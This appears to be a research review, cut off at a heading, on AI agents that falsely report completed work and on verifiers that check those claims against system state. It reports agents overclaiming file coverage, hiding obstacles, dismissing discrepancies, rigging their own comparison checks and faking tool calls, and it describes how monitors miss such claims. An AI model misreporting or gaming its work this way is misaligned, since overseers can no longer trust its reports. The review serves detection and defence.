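The models' ranking for honesty depends on whether silence about an incomplete review counts as misleading. If only explicit false claims count, Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest, but if silence also counts, three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 was never silent, and either admitted or denied that a review was incomplete.

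The coverage test is lenient. It counts a file as touched if the agent saw one line of it, so an agent that saw one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

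#### What the false claims concealed

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. When agents had read all the evidence for a defect, they reported it 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Scenarios varied in both the difficulty of their defects and the rate of false claims, which could explain part of this difference. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, though their users knew the review was partial. This rate was higher partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

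#### Delegating to subagents

Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models, either requiring or prohibiting subagents. Requiring them increased the share of complete reviews in both families but did little to make agents more honest about the incomplete ones. In 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agent still claimed full coverage. Including those where the agent didn't mention that the review was incomplete, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

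Among incomplete Claude reviews, a larger share were misleading when the main agent used subagents. The main agent might be repeating its subagents' claims without verifying them, which Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can do. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because subagents helped complete some reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, so the two groups of incomplete reviews may not have been alike.

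#### How far the rates generalise

The researchers made the scenarios demanding, with large collections, nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread over several files, because simpler collections hadn't reliably produced the behaviour. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and an agent entering a single invoice has far less to skip. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. A Claude model also decided which reports disclosed a gap, which may have biased the results in the other direction.

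### Reports from everyday coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and agents. The researchers first collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some in more than one category.

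| Error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

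Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then pushed them somewhere that didn't fulfill the developer's request. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a mock host program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it still hung when the user tried again.

Only 13 of the 339 claims in Yang and colleagues' study misreported what the agent had done or when, whereas OverclaimBench found hundreds of false claims about what agents had read. The results are compatible because the study started from errors users had noticed. Developers soon notice when a plugin hangs, but they have little reason to suspect that an agent never opened a file.

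A separate random sample gives a better idea of how common unfaithful claims are. Of its 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one, and 100 contained more than one. This rate isn't comparable with the rates of false success, since a report on a successful task can still get a minor count wrong. In the cases that users had challenged, sorting out the problem took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

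The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a report and compare it with the preceding trace, using the categories of error they had found as a guide. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same report and trace and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims | Macro-F1 |
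|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 93.1% |
| Baseline | 78.8% | 59.7% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful ones. The published rates imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these, compared with about 195 for the baseline, and raised fewer false alarms. But the test excluded claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute. This would often exclude silent failures like Run 4, so the 87% detection rate applies only to errors that a careful reader of the trace could find.

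### Discrepancies explained away and obstacles left out

Some agents report success despite having evidence to the contrary in front of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 45 tasks, out of 63, that the model Kimi K3 failed on a benchmark of difficult command-line work, running in a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of these failures the agent left a closing report, and in every report it said it had verified all the requirements. Even if the agent also said this after all 18 successful runs, the statement would be false about two-thirds of the time.

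In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy while checking its work but dismissed it. It blamed a fault in its own test, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. The benchmark's grader then failed the dismissed item in all three cases.

The same agent also had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference pixel for pixel. It didn't have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare against. It fixed some real errors, then eliminated the remaining differences by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output. It reported a pixel-perfect match, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. These cases come from one model in one harness, with one run per task, but they show why an agent's report that all checks passed is weak evidence when the agent chose the checks.

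Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, found related errors in agents that search for answers to questions with several conditions. They use the term "illusory completion" for a run in which the agent treats the question as resolved although it hasn't confirmed every condition. An evaluating model tracks, for each condition, whether the search results support it and whether the agent appears to believe it. This revealed four patterns:

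- The agent asserts that a condition holds without any evidence.
- The agent overlooks evidence that a condition doesn't hold.
- The agent repeats fruitless searches and then gives up and answers.
- The agent answers without ever addressing one of the conditions.

An answer can be right and still count as unverified, much as Run 3 saved a correct invoice without the required match.

An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle that stopped it. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception" and covers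 it in a separate section.

### How confident agents are in their own success

An agent could report a probability of success instead of just "done". These estimates are well calibrated if runs rated at 70% succeed about 70% of the time, and they discriminate well if successful runs receive higher estimates than failed ones. An agent that always answered 70% would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of its runs succeeded, but its estimates would be useless for deciding which runs to check.

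Models' estimates of their own success are poorly calibrated and tend to be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

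Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The later reviews may do worse because a finished run contains a persuasive account of why each step was right.

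Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding agents in text-based environments when their stated confidence matched the eventual result. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they were likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An agent entering invoices might similarly learn that handwritten ones often go wrong, but be unable to tell that today's save failed. Such an estimate could help a company decide which jobs to give to a person, but it couldn't replace a check of the finished entry. The evidence comes mainly from small models and simple environments.

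### Does a fresh call do better?

A company might hope to get a more honest answer by showing the recording to the same model in a new conversation. In the cleanest test, one model would judge the same runs twice, once as the agent and once from the recording. Existing experiments address the question less directly, in different ways.

Asking an agent to re-check its work within the same run seems to achieve little. The openJiuwen harness prompts agents to re-check every requirement before they finish, and it sent this prompt in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks. The prompt led to extra testing but didn't decide the result in any of the matched runs the researchers compared. In the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating its faulty comparison.

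Judging a run in a new conversation removes the agent's commitment to its earlier reasoning, but the agent's closing message still influences the judge. Advani gave τ²-bench transcripts to five model judges and measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, compared with 0.58 when the message was included. Judges also rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs that admitted failure, even when both had failed.

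Advani reports an even lower best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but that result is weak evidence against the judges. The test compared false successes with honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would call every one a failure and also score about 0.5.

Changing the question can make a model's assessment more accurate. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, the best calibration came from telling the model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. FaithDetector and its baseline both made a fresh call to the same model with the same evidence, but FaithDetector compared each claim with the records and found 87% of the unfaithful ones, while the baseline asked an open question and found 60%. A company that uses a fresh call should therefore ask the model to check specific claims against the trace. It will still need a verifier with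 access to the system to reject a false claim about a save that failed silently.

A model may also favour its own work when judging. All three models did so in the WebVoyager experiments by He and colleagues, but those models are now old. One of Advani's judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the eight agents tested, but the published scores combine all eight agents' runs, so we can't tell from them whether it favoured its own.

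### Why agents claim too much

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which concern training. They didn't test either one.

One explanation for agents' false claims of success is that graders reward the appearance of success. If a grader reads only the final report, or doesn't check it carefully, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to be complete. Training would then discourage honest reports. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a similar effect in a model trained to simulate software environments. It learned to add assurances of success to its simulated tool results, which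 raised its scores from a model judge but not its accuracy.

The other possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, which left graders no false reports to reward. An agent that had learned to complete the work would then have behaved the same as one that had learned to report completion. They would differ only later, on work so long or tedious that reporting it done takes much less effort than doing it. The evidence for this is indirect. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, but the same pattern would be expected if graders had rewarded appearances.

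Difficulty doesn't always have this effect. In Advani's study, agents claimed success in 88% of failed AppWorld runs on the easiest tasks and 70% of those on the hardest. Hard tasks could still produce more false claims in total, since agents fail them more often.

Poor record-keeping may also be part of the cause. Ko and colleagues gave search agents a running list of the conditions they had confirmed. The list reduced unverified answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. It should have made less difference if the agents had only been presenting unfinished work as finished. A similar list might help an agent that has lost track of which files it opened, but it wouldn't help one that saw a discrepancy and dismissed it.

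#### Training on impossible tasks

If training never distinguished completing a task from reporting it complete, the obvious remedy is to include tasks where an accurate report differs from a claim of success. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on infeasible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

The behaviour was still common in models released later. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of those runs were misleading if failing to mention that the review was incomplete also counts. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because the researchers had no version of the same models without it for comparison. The training may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, which is a different skill from admitting that they skipped part of a possible one. The omissions in GPT-6.2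 are harder to explain this way, because training on infeasible tasks should teach a model to report obstacles such as a missing file.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem while the rest of training still rewards agents for appearing to finish. They recommend comparing final reports with the full trace to see whether an intervention has made the reports more accurate or only improved the work. The comparison requires a trace the agent can't alter. In a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected the scorer to inspect those records.

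## Checking a completion claim against the state of the system

Even if nothing on the screen revealed Run 4's failed save, one query to the accounting database would, because it would return no invoice.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe the screen and the query as two functions of a program's internal state. Let f(s) be the picture of a state s, and g(s) the answer to a database query. If s₁ and s₄ are the final states of Runs 1 and 4, then in a program that never confirms a save

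f(s₁) = f(s₄), but g(s₁) ≠ g(s₄)

A judge that sees only the picture can't recover the difference, however well it reads images.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded screens and action log | What the agent saw and tried, in what order, including messages that have since vanished | Whether a change lasted, if the program showed no result |
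| A fresh view of the interface | What the program shows now, including layout and appearance | Whether an edit still open on the screen has been saved, and how it got there |
| Files and database records | What the program stored | How the agent reached the result, and whether the stored value is the right one |

A fresh view is most useful after the program has reloaded its data. A new screenshot of the form left open in Run 4 would still show the amount and due date, while a reloaded list of invoices would show that the new one is missing. Stored records are more direct evidence, but they don't help with every task. For example, someone has to look at a chart to check that the agent laid it out without overlapping labels.

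### VeriCUA, from context to verdict

VeriCUA, which Sun, Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, combines all three kinds of evidence. It starts after the agent has stopped. With access to the live system, it works as follows:

1. **Inspect the context.** The verifier finds out which applications, folders and databases exist and how the databases are organised.
2. **Write requirements.** A model turns the instruction into separate requirements. Hard ones must hold for the task to succeed, and soft ones are additional checks. Every hard requirement must follow from the instruction. If the verifier discovers that a program keeps its notes in a certain folder, it looks there, but a note saved elsewhere can still pass.
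3. **Choose checks.** For each hard requirement, a model writes two checks, in different places where possible. A check is a list of reads, such as a database query or a new screenshot, with a test of what they return.
4. **Label the evidence.** The software that runs the checks labels each result. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file, a query result or a screenshot taken after an action. *Asserted* evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its closing message. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement holds.
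5. **Mark each requirement.** A requirement is "met" if one attested read of stored data confirms it. It is "unmet" if two separate checks refute it. Otherwise it is "unknown".
6. **Decide or abstain.** The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains.

The last two steps follow fixed rules, so a persuasive closing message can't change how they combine the findings. It makes sense to require two refutations but only one confirmation, because a query that returns nothing may have searched the wrong place.

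Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, similarly distinguish "record" evidence, from the agent's logged tool calls, from "world" evidence, from the files and environment it left behind. Their system never accepts a final result on record evidence alone. It also writes the acceptance criteria without seeing the agent's account or the agent's files, so that the agent can't narrow the goal to whatever it managed to do.

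### The invoice runs under these rules

For the invoice task, the hard requirements would be that the ledger contains exactly one new invoice from this supplier, with the right amount and the right due date. VeriCUA's instructions treat counts as exact, so an invoice entered twice would fail. In Run 4, the evidence on the first requirement might look like this:

| Evidence | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
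| The agent's message that it saved the invoice | Asserted | Prompts a check |
| The logged click on save | Asserted | Prompts a check |
| The last screenshot, showing the completed form | Attested | Supports what the form showed, but not that the program saved it |
| A query that finds no new invoice | Attested | First refutation |
| A supplier balance unchanged since before the run | Attested | Second refutation |

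Run 4 fails because the requirement is unmet. If the verifier had run only one of the last two checks, it would abstain because whether the requirement was met would be unknown. Run 1 passes once queries confirm the record, its amount and its due date. Run 3 also passes, because the skipped purchase-order match isn't part of the goal.

### Results with access to the live system

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with a single-pass judge, which was given only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a model that wrote one checking script per task. The benchmarks' own scripts supplied the reference labels.

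| Benchmark | False positive rate, single-pass judge | False positive rate, generated script | False positive rate, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA roughly halved the single-pass judge's false positive rate on the first two benchmarks and cut it by more than three-quarters on the third. It also rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports, more than either alternative in any of the three environments. In one run, the agent was supposed to record a single video but made three clips. Both alternatives passed it, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

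The agents and all the judges ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so these verdicts are self-assessments in the sense that a fresh call to the same model produced them. They show how much inspecting the system can improve such an assessment.

This test compared VeriCUA with a judge that sees one screenshot and left out the Universal Verifier, which is harder to beat. The AndroidWorld result also rests on few errors. VeriCUA wrongly passed three runs, and the published rates imply that the single-pass judge wrongly passed six.

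A further test on AndroidWorld separates the effect of stored data from that of the rules. Reading files and databases raised the share of runs VeriCUA decided from 45% to 82%, and the share of successful runs it recognised from 57.6% to 87.9%. Both versions produced three false positives. When the screen did not show whether a requirement had been met, the rules made the verifier abstain instead of guessing, and access to the data let it decide many of those cases.

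### What abstention buys and costs

VeriCUA abstained on about 80 of the 361 OSWorld runs. These runs were hard to judge, and the published rates imply that slightly more than half of them were successes. Giving them all the same verdict would have added about 40 errors, either as false positives or as rejected successful runs.

Sun, Yu and colleagues count an abstention as a failure when they compute overall accuracy and recall. This suits their main purpose, which is to select good runs as training examples, because losing a good run does little harm. The same rule would work badly in an accounts department, where an agent that re-entered every unconfirmed invoice would create duplicates. Runs that end in an abstention should go to a person, who would have to review 30 of every 100 runs at ScienceBoard's rate.

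Repeating the check reduces this work if it brings in new evidence. On a set of difficult AndroidWorld runs, Sun, Yu and colleagues combined several passes by keeping any verdict that no other pass contradicted. Three passes of the same kind decided 78% of the runs. Adding a fourth that could also look at images raised this to 87%, with two false positives and two successful runs marked as failures. A majority vote that treated abstentions as failures marked about 20 successful runs as failures.

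Inspection also takes time and money. One VeriCUA pass on AndroidWorld took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script.

### When only a recording is left

Many runs reach a reviewer after the system has changed or the test machine is gone. For these runs, VeriCUA can search only the saved screens and logs. It makes up to three passes, each looking first for support and then for refutations, and counts a requirement as met only if every completed pass finds attested support. In the published results, if the search is inconclusive, VeriCUA uses the verdict that a single-pass judge gave before the search instead of abstaining. It used this earlier verdict for 23% of the WebArena recordings.

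On the hard subset of OSReward, 284 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA was 70.4% accurate, compared with 57.4% to 65.7% for three other judges using the same model. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, reached 69.7% with a single call. On the full set of 1,019 recordings, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for one call to its own model and 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Searching a recording more thoroughly seems to help mainly with difficult cases, and a better model can help as much. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per OSReward recording, ten times as many as the three other judges combined.

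### Access alone is not enough

A verifier can miss a failed save even when it has access to the record that would reveal it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a test very similar to Run 4. They took recorded runs of a personal assistant and deleted from the final state a value that a tool had reported. Each of the 49 altered runs had an intact counterpart. A verifier's score was the share of altered runs it caught minus the share of intact runs it wrongly flagged, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

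| Verifier | Evidence it could use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron (Sanayei and colleagues' system) | Trace and final state | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | Changes between the initial and final states | 1.00 |
| Gandalf, with the trace added | Trace and final state | −0.10 |
| Autorubric, with the trace added | Trace only | −0.20 |

Gandalf had the same two sources as Sauron but flagged intact runs slightly more often than altered ones. Sauron's instructions tell it to use the trace for leads and compare it with the state. A model first proposes a claim, such as "the saved amount is 480", and cites the location of the evidence. A program compares exact values with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited material. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

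Sauron caught 97% of the altered runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault, and flagged 2% of the intact ones. The researchers planted all these faults in runs by a single model, so agents' own failures may be harder to catch.

Once a verifier has good evidence, disagreements come mainly from the wording of the requirements. Sanayei and colleagues also compared Sauron with human labels on 2,586 criteria and found 65 disagreements, 62 of them about how to read the criterion. For example, Sauron failed a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the criterion said May 22, 2026.

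#### SCOUT writes its checks first

*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits what a requirement may contain, to prevent overly strict readings of the instruction. A model writes the completion checks from the instruction and, if available, a screenshot of the starting state, before it sees what the agent did. It may include a requirement only if the instruction provides an objective test for it, so "clean up the folder" doesn't become "the folder must be empty". A second model then investigates using shell commands, Python, the live interface and saved screenshots. The screenshots can show evidence that has since disappeared, such as a submitted form.

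SCOUT scored an F1 of 74.5 for completion, compared with 40.0 to 56.7 for three judges that used screenshots and 65.2 to 68.7 for other verifiers with tools. In related experiments, the same agent completed between 43% and 50% of its tasks. If it completed a similar share here, a judge that always answered "complete" would score 60 to 67, above all three screenshot judges. SCOUT's lead over the other verifiers with tools is less certain, because each of them judged a fresh set of runs. When the agent ran on a different model, the competing verifier VAGEN scored 79.7 and SCOUT 76.7.

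#### Complete, but harmful

SCOUT judges safety separately from task completion, and one of its cases shows why a single verdict can mislead. A user asked an agent to change the permissions of files in a folder and "any related parent directories". The agent changed permissions throughout the user's home directory, which let other accounts on the machine read password databases. SCOUT judged the task complete but the run unsafe.

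The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* reports separately on completion, process quality, efficiency, side effects, the causes of failure and its own uncertainty. An agent that recorded an invoice correctly but overwrote the supplier's bank details could receive a good completion rating and a warning about a side effect. The developers use these ratings to choose training examples, but an accounts department could use them to decide which runs need attention first.

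Sauron, by contrast, has only two verdicts. If it runs out of time or can't find the evidence, it marks the criterion unmet and adds a note that evidence was missing. A company using it would need to read those notes to tell an invoice that wasn't saved from one that Sauron couldn't look up.

### Where inspection fails

#### Systems that allow no reads

If a supplier's program on a remote desktop offers no database access, the verifier can still request a fresh view. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a separate verifier that takes new screenshots, requires visible evidence of the change, and checks that protected fields still show their old values. This could expose the problem in Run 4 if the new view shows the invoice list, and could catch overwritten bank details if they are on the screen.

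A stricter prompt cannot replace such a view. *CANDID* (2026) instructs its verifier to accept a save only if the current screenshot or the recent record shows that the program committed it, and to prefer false negatives to false positives. If the program never confirms a save, this rule rejects Run 1 along with Run 4.

#### Checks that look in the wrong place

The generated scripts in the VeriCUA test had full access to the machine, yet on ScienceBoard they rarely rejected a false claim of completion. The models wrote the scripts without first inspecting the application, and some scripts queried the wrong location. In an accounting system, for example, a script might find an invoice in a table of drafts and report it as posted.

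The agent's own files can also mislead a verifier. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only 8. StateAct's verifier caught the error because it must find the item the task names and ignore evidence found only in a side file. But Sun, Chen and colleagues' system wrongly verified a failed run in two test tasks because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind.

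#### The right record with the wrong value

A query can show that the ledger contains 480, but not that 480 is correct. To check that, the verifier has to read the original invoice, which it may misread in the same way as the agent. StateAct's verifier is given only the instruction and access to the machine, without the agent's account or an answer key. It passed 68 of the 76 flawed runs it examined on a benchmark of long desktop tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that a check for missing, misplaced or badly formatted output could have caught only 14 of them. Most of the rest contained wrong values or rested on a misreading of the task. State access therefore helps much more with Run 4 than with an agent that misunderstood the invoice.

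#### Verifiers that change what they inspect

Opening a record to check it can lock it, mark it as read or change what is on the screen. VeriCUA permits only a fixed list of reads and compares digital fingerprints of the data taken before and after the inspection. It reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the display. Chen and colleagues rely more on instructions. SCOUT's investigating model can click and run commands but is instructed not to continue or repair the task. NorthCUA's evaluator can also operate the live interface, so the system saves evidence of the final state first and logs the evaluator's actions separately. A reviewer can then tell whether the agent or the evaluator made a change. On a live accounting system, an account with read-only permission would be safer than any of these instructions.

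#### Errors in the reference labels

About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were runs that the official script had wrongly marked as failures. Counting those runs as successes lowers VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to roughly 5% (10 of about 183 failed runs). The same correction would probably lower the other judges' rates too.

Sun, Yu and colleagues also examined 81 recorded runs on which VeriCUA disagreed with the official label. A model from another family, shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 runs and with the official label on 20, and reached no firm verdict on 10. This is moderate evidence in VeriCUA's favor, because the model was given only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, so it too could have missed a failed save.

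Official checks can also be too lenient. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a programming task in which a solution had to satisfy a given equation for any small matrix. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one fixed matrix of each size, and a faulty solution passed. Their verifier searched 4,083 inputs and found one for which the solution violated the equation.

#### Facts that the final state doesn't keep

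Under VeriCUA's instructions for judging recordings, "the route does not matter" if the final state is right. This rule is reasonable for checking completion, but a verifier that must also judge the procedure needs the trace. When Sanayei and colleagues removed the Sauron verifier's access to the trace, its F1 on a mixed test of outcomes and procedures fell from 0.96 to 0.81, the largest drop of any change they tried.

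## Deciding when to stop

After each action, an agent must either act again or end the run. Many agents make this choice almost by default. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In at least three, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, the run ends when the model writes a reply without calling a tool. Some frameworks also limit the number of turns, but reaching the limit doesn't show whether the agent has finished.

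An agent can stop before it reaches the goal, as in Run 2, where it never saved the invoice. Stopping early can also disrupt later work. *SHIELDA* (2025), which classifies the ways agent workflows go wrong, describes a group of agents in which one produced a design and halted, so the agents that should have built or tested it never started.

An agent can also keep working after reaching the goal. If the agent in Run 1 doesn't detect that its save worked, it may enter the invoice again, and the company may pay the supplier twice.

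### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that, on the evidence so far, the run has reached its goal with probability *p*. Three other quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost of one more step.
- *L* is the loss if the agent stops and the work is unfinished.
- *H* is the harm if the agent acts again on finished work.

Assume for simplicity that one more step would complete an unfinished run. Then

expected loss from stopping = (1 − *p*)*L*

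expected loss from continuing = *c* + *pH*

and the agent should stop when

*p* > (*L* − *c*) / (*L* + *H*)

In the invoice example, suppose a step costs $1, an unpaid invoice costs $100 and removing a duplicate entry costs $20. The agent should stop once *p* exceeds 99/120, or about 0.83. If a duplicate costs $300 because the supplier is slow to return the money, the threshold falls to about 0.25. The lower threshold means that entering the invoice again is a bad way to settle the doubt, not that a 25% chance of completion is good enough.

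An agent that is unsure whether it has finished should check before it acts again. A read-only step, such as reloading the list of invoices, does not harm finished work, so *H* = 0 and the threshold rises to 0.99. When *p* = 0.85 and a duplicate costs $20, the expected loss is $15 for stopping, $18 for entering the invoice again, and little more than $1 for reloading the list.

The rule works well only if the estimate of *p* is accurate. *CaRT* (2025), which trains models to decide when they have gathered enough information, likewise notes that good stopping depends on accurate estimates of the value of stopping and of continuing. Agents tend to overestimate their own success, so developers often add a verifier.

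### What repeated checks do

A simple design would run the verifier after every step and stop as soon as it accepts. If each check wrongly accepts an unfinished run with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With *a* = 0.08 and 20 checks, this probability is 1 − 0.92²⁰ = 0.81. With *a* = 0.01, it is 0.18. These values of *a* are the Universal Verifier's false positive rates on its two test sets, though its developers measured them on runs that had ended.

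Extra checks also help, because a verifier that wrongly rejects a finished run may accept it the next time. The last column below uses the Universal Verifier's false negative rate of 0.31, measured on the same test set as its false positive rate of 0.08.

| Independent checks | Unfinished run accepted at least once (*a* = 0.08) | Unfinished run accepted at least once (*a* = 0.01) | Finished run rejected every time |
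|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 34% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 81% | 18% | Almost never |

Many systems check only when the agent proposes to stop, which reduces the number of checks. On one model in *CANDID*, such proposals triggered a check at 4.6% of steps. The proposal is also evidence that the agent has reached the goal. Halfway through an invoice, the chance that it has done so might be 1%, and an acceptance by the verifier with the 8% error rate would raise that only to 8%. When the agent proposes to stop, the chance might be 60%, and the same acceptance would raise it to 93%.

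Letting the agent resubmit until the verifier accepts makes it more likely that an unfinished run will pass. Five submissions of the same unfinished run have a 34% chance of at least one being accepted. In *CANDID*'s experiments, a small model repeated its claim 73.4% of the time after a verifier rejected it and explained why. A second submission warrants another check only if the agent has changed something or found new evidence since the first.

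#### When the errors are correlated

Checks of the same screen by the same model are rarely independent. If the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same evidence, 20 checks of an unchanged run would carry the same 8% chance of a wrong acceptance as one check.

Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that 5% of unfinished runs pass every check, as a silent failure like Run 4 might, and that each check of the others independently has about a 3% chance of wrongly accepting the run. A single check still has an 8% error rate, but the probability that at least one of 20 checks accepts an unfinished run falls from 0.81 to 0.50.

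Correlation has the opposite effect when several checks must all agree before the run can end. Four independent checks, each with an 8% error rate, would all accept an unfinished run about 4 times in 100,000. With the correlated errors just described, they would all accept it 5% of the time, which is hardly safer than the 8% for a single check.

### Agents that reach the goal and carry on

Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that never turns on a lamp and one that turns it on but then keeps moving around until time runs out. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test of 1,000 simulated household tasks that distinguishes these two failures. The agent sees only a first-person view, gets no signal that an action worked, and must end by reporting the result. VIGIL records whether the agent reached the goal (W) and whether it both reached the goal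 and reported it correctly (B).

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Goal reached and reported (B) | Most notable error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report in 24.6% of tasks |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report in 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report in 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report in 69.9% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL succeeded in fewer than half of the 399 tasks where it reached the goal. In 201 of them, it used up its remaining steps, mostly moving around, and never reported. Slow recognition doesn't seem to be the cause, because when the ten main models did report correctly, each took an average of only one or two steps to do so after reaching the goal.

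An agent can have a small gap between W and B and still judge its success poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 reported success so readily that it rarely missed a real one, but most of its reports were false. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. The agents may have misjudged the scene or reported success as a way to quit.

Chen and colleagues then told agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, but not whether they had reached the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal more often (up 13.9 points) and reported nearly all of the extra successes. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its B rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ended without reporting anything. An agent can therefore become slower to claim success without getting much better at recognising it. The models range from current to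 quite old, and an office program gives more feedback than these simulated houses, so the rates won't apply directly to office work.

#### Coding agents that finish early and stop late

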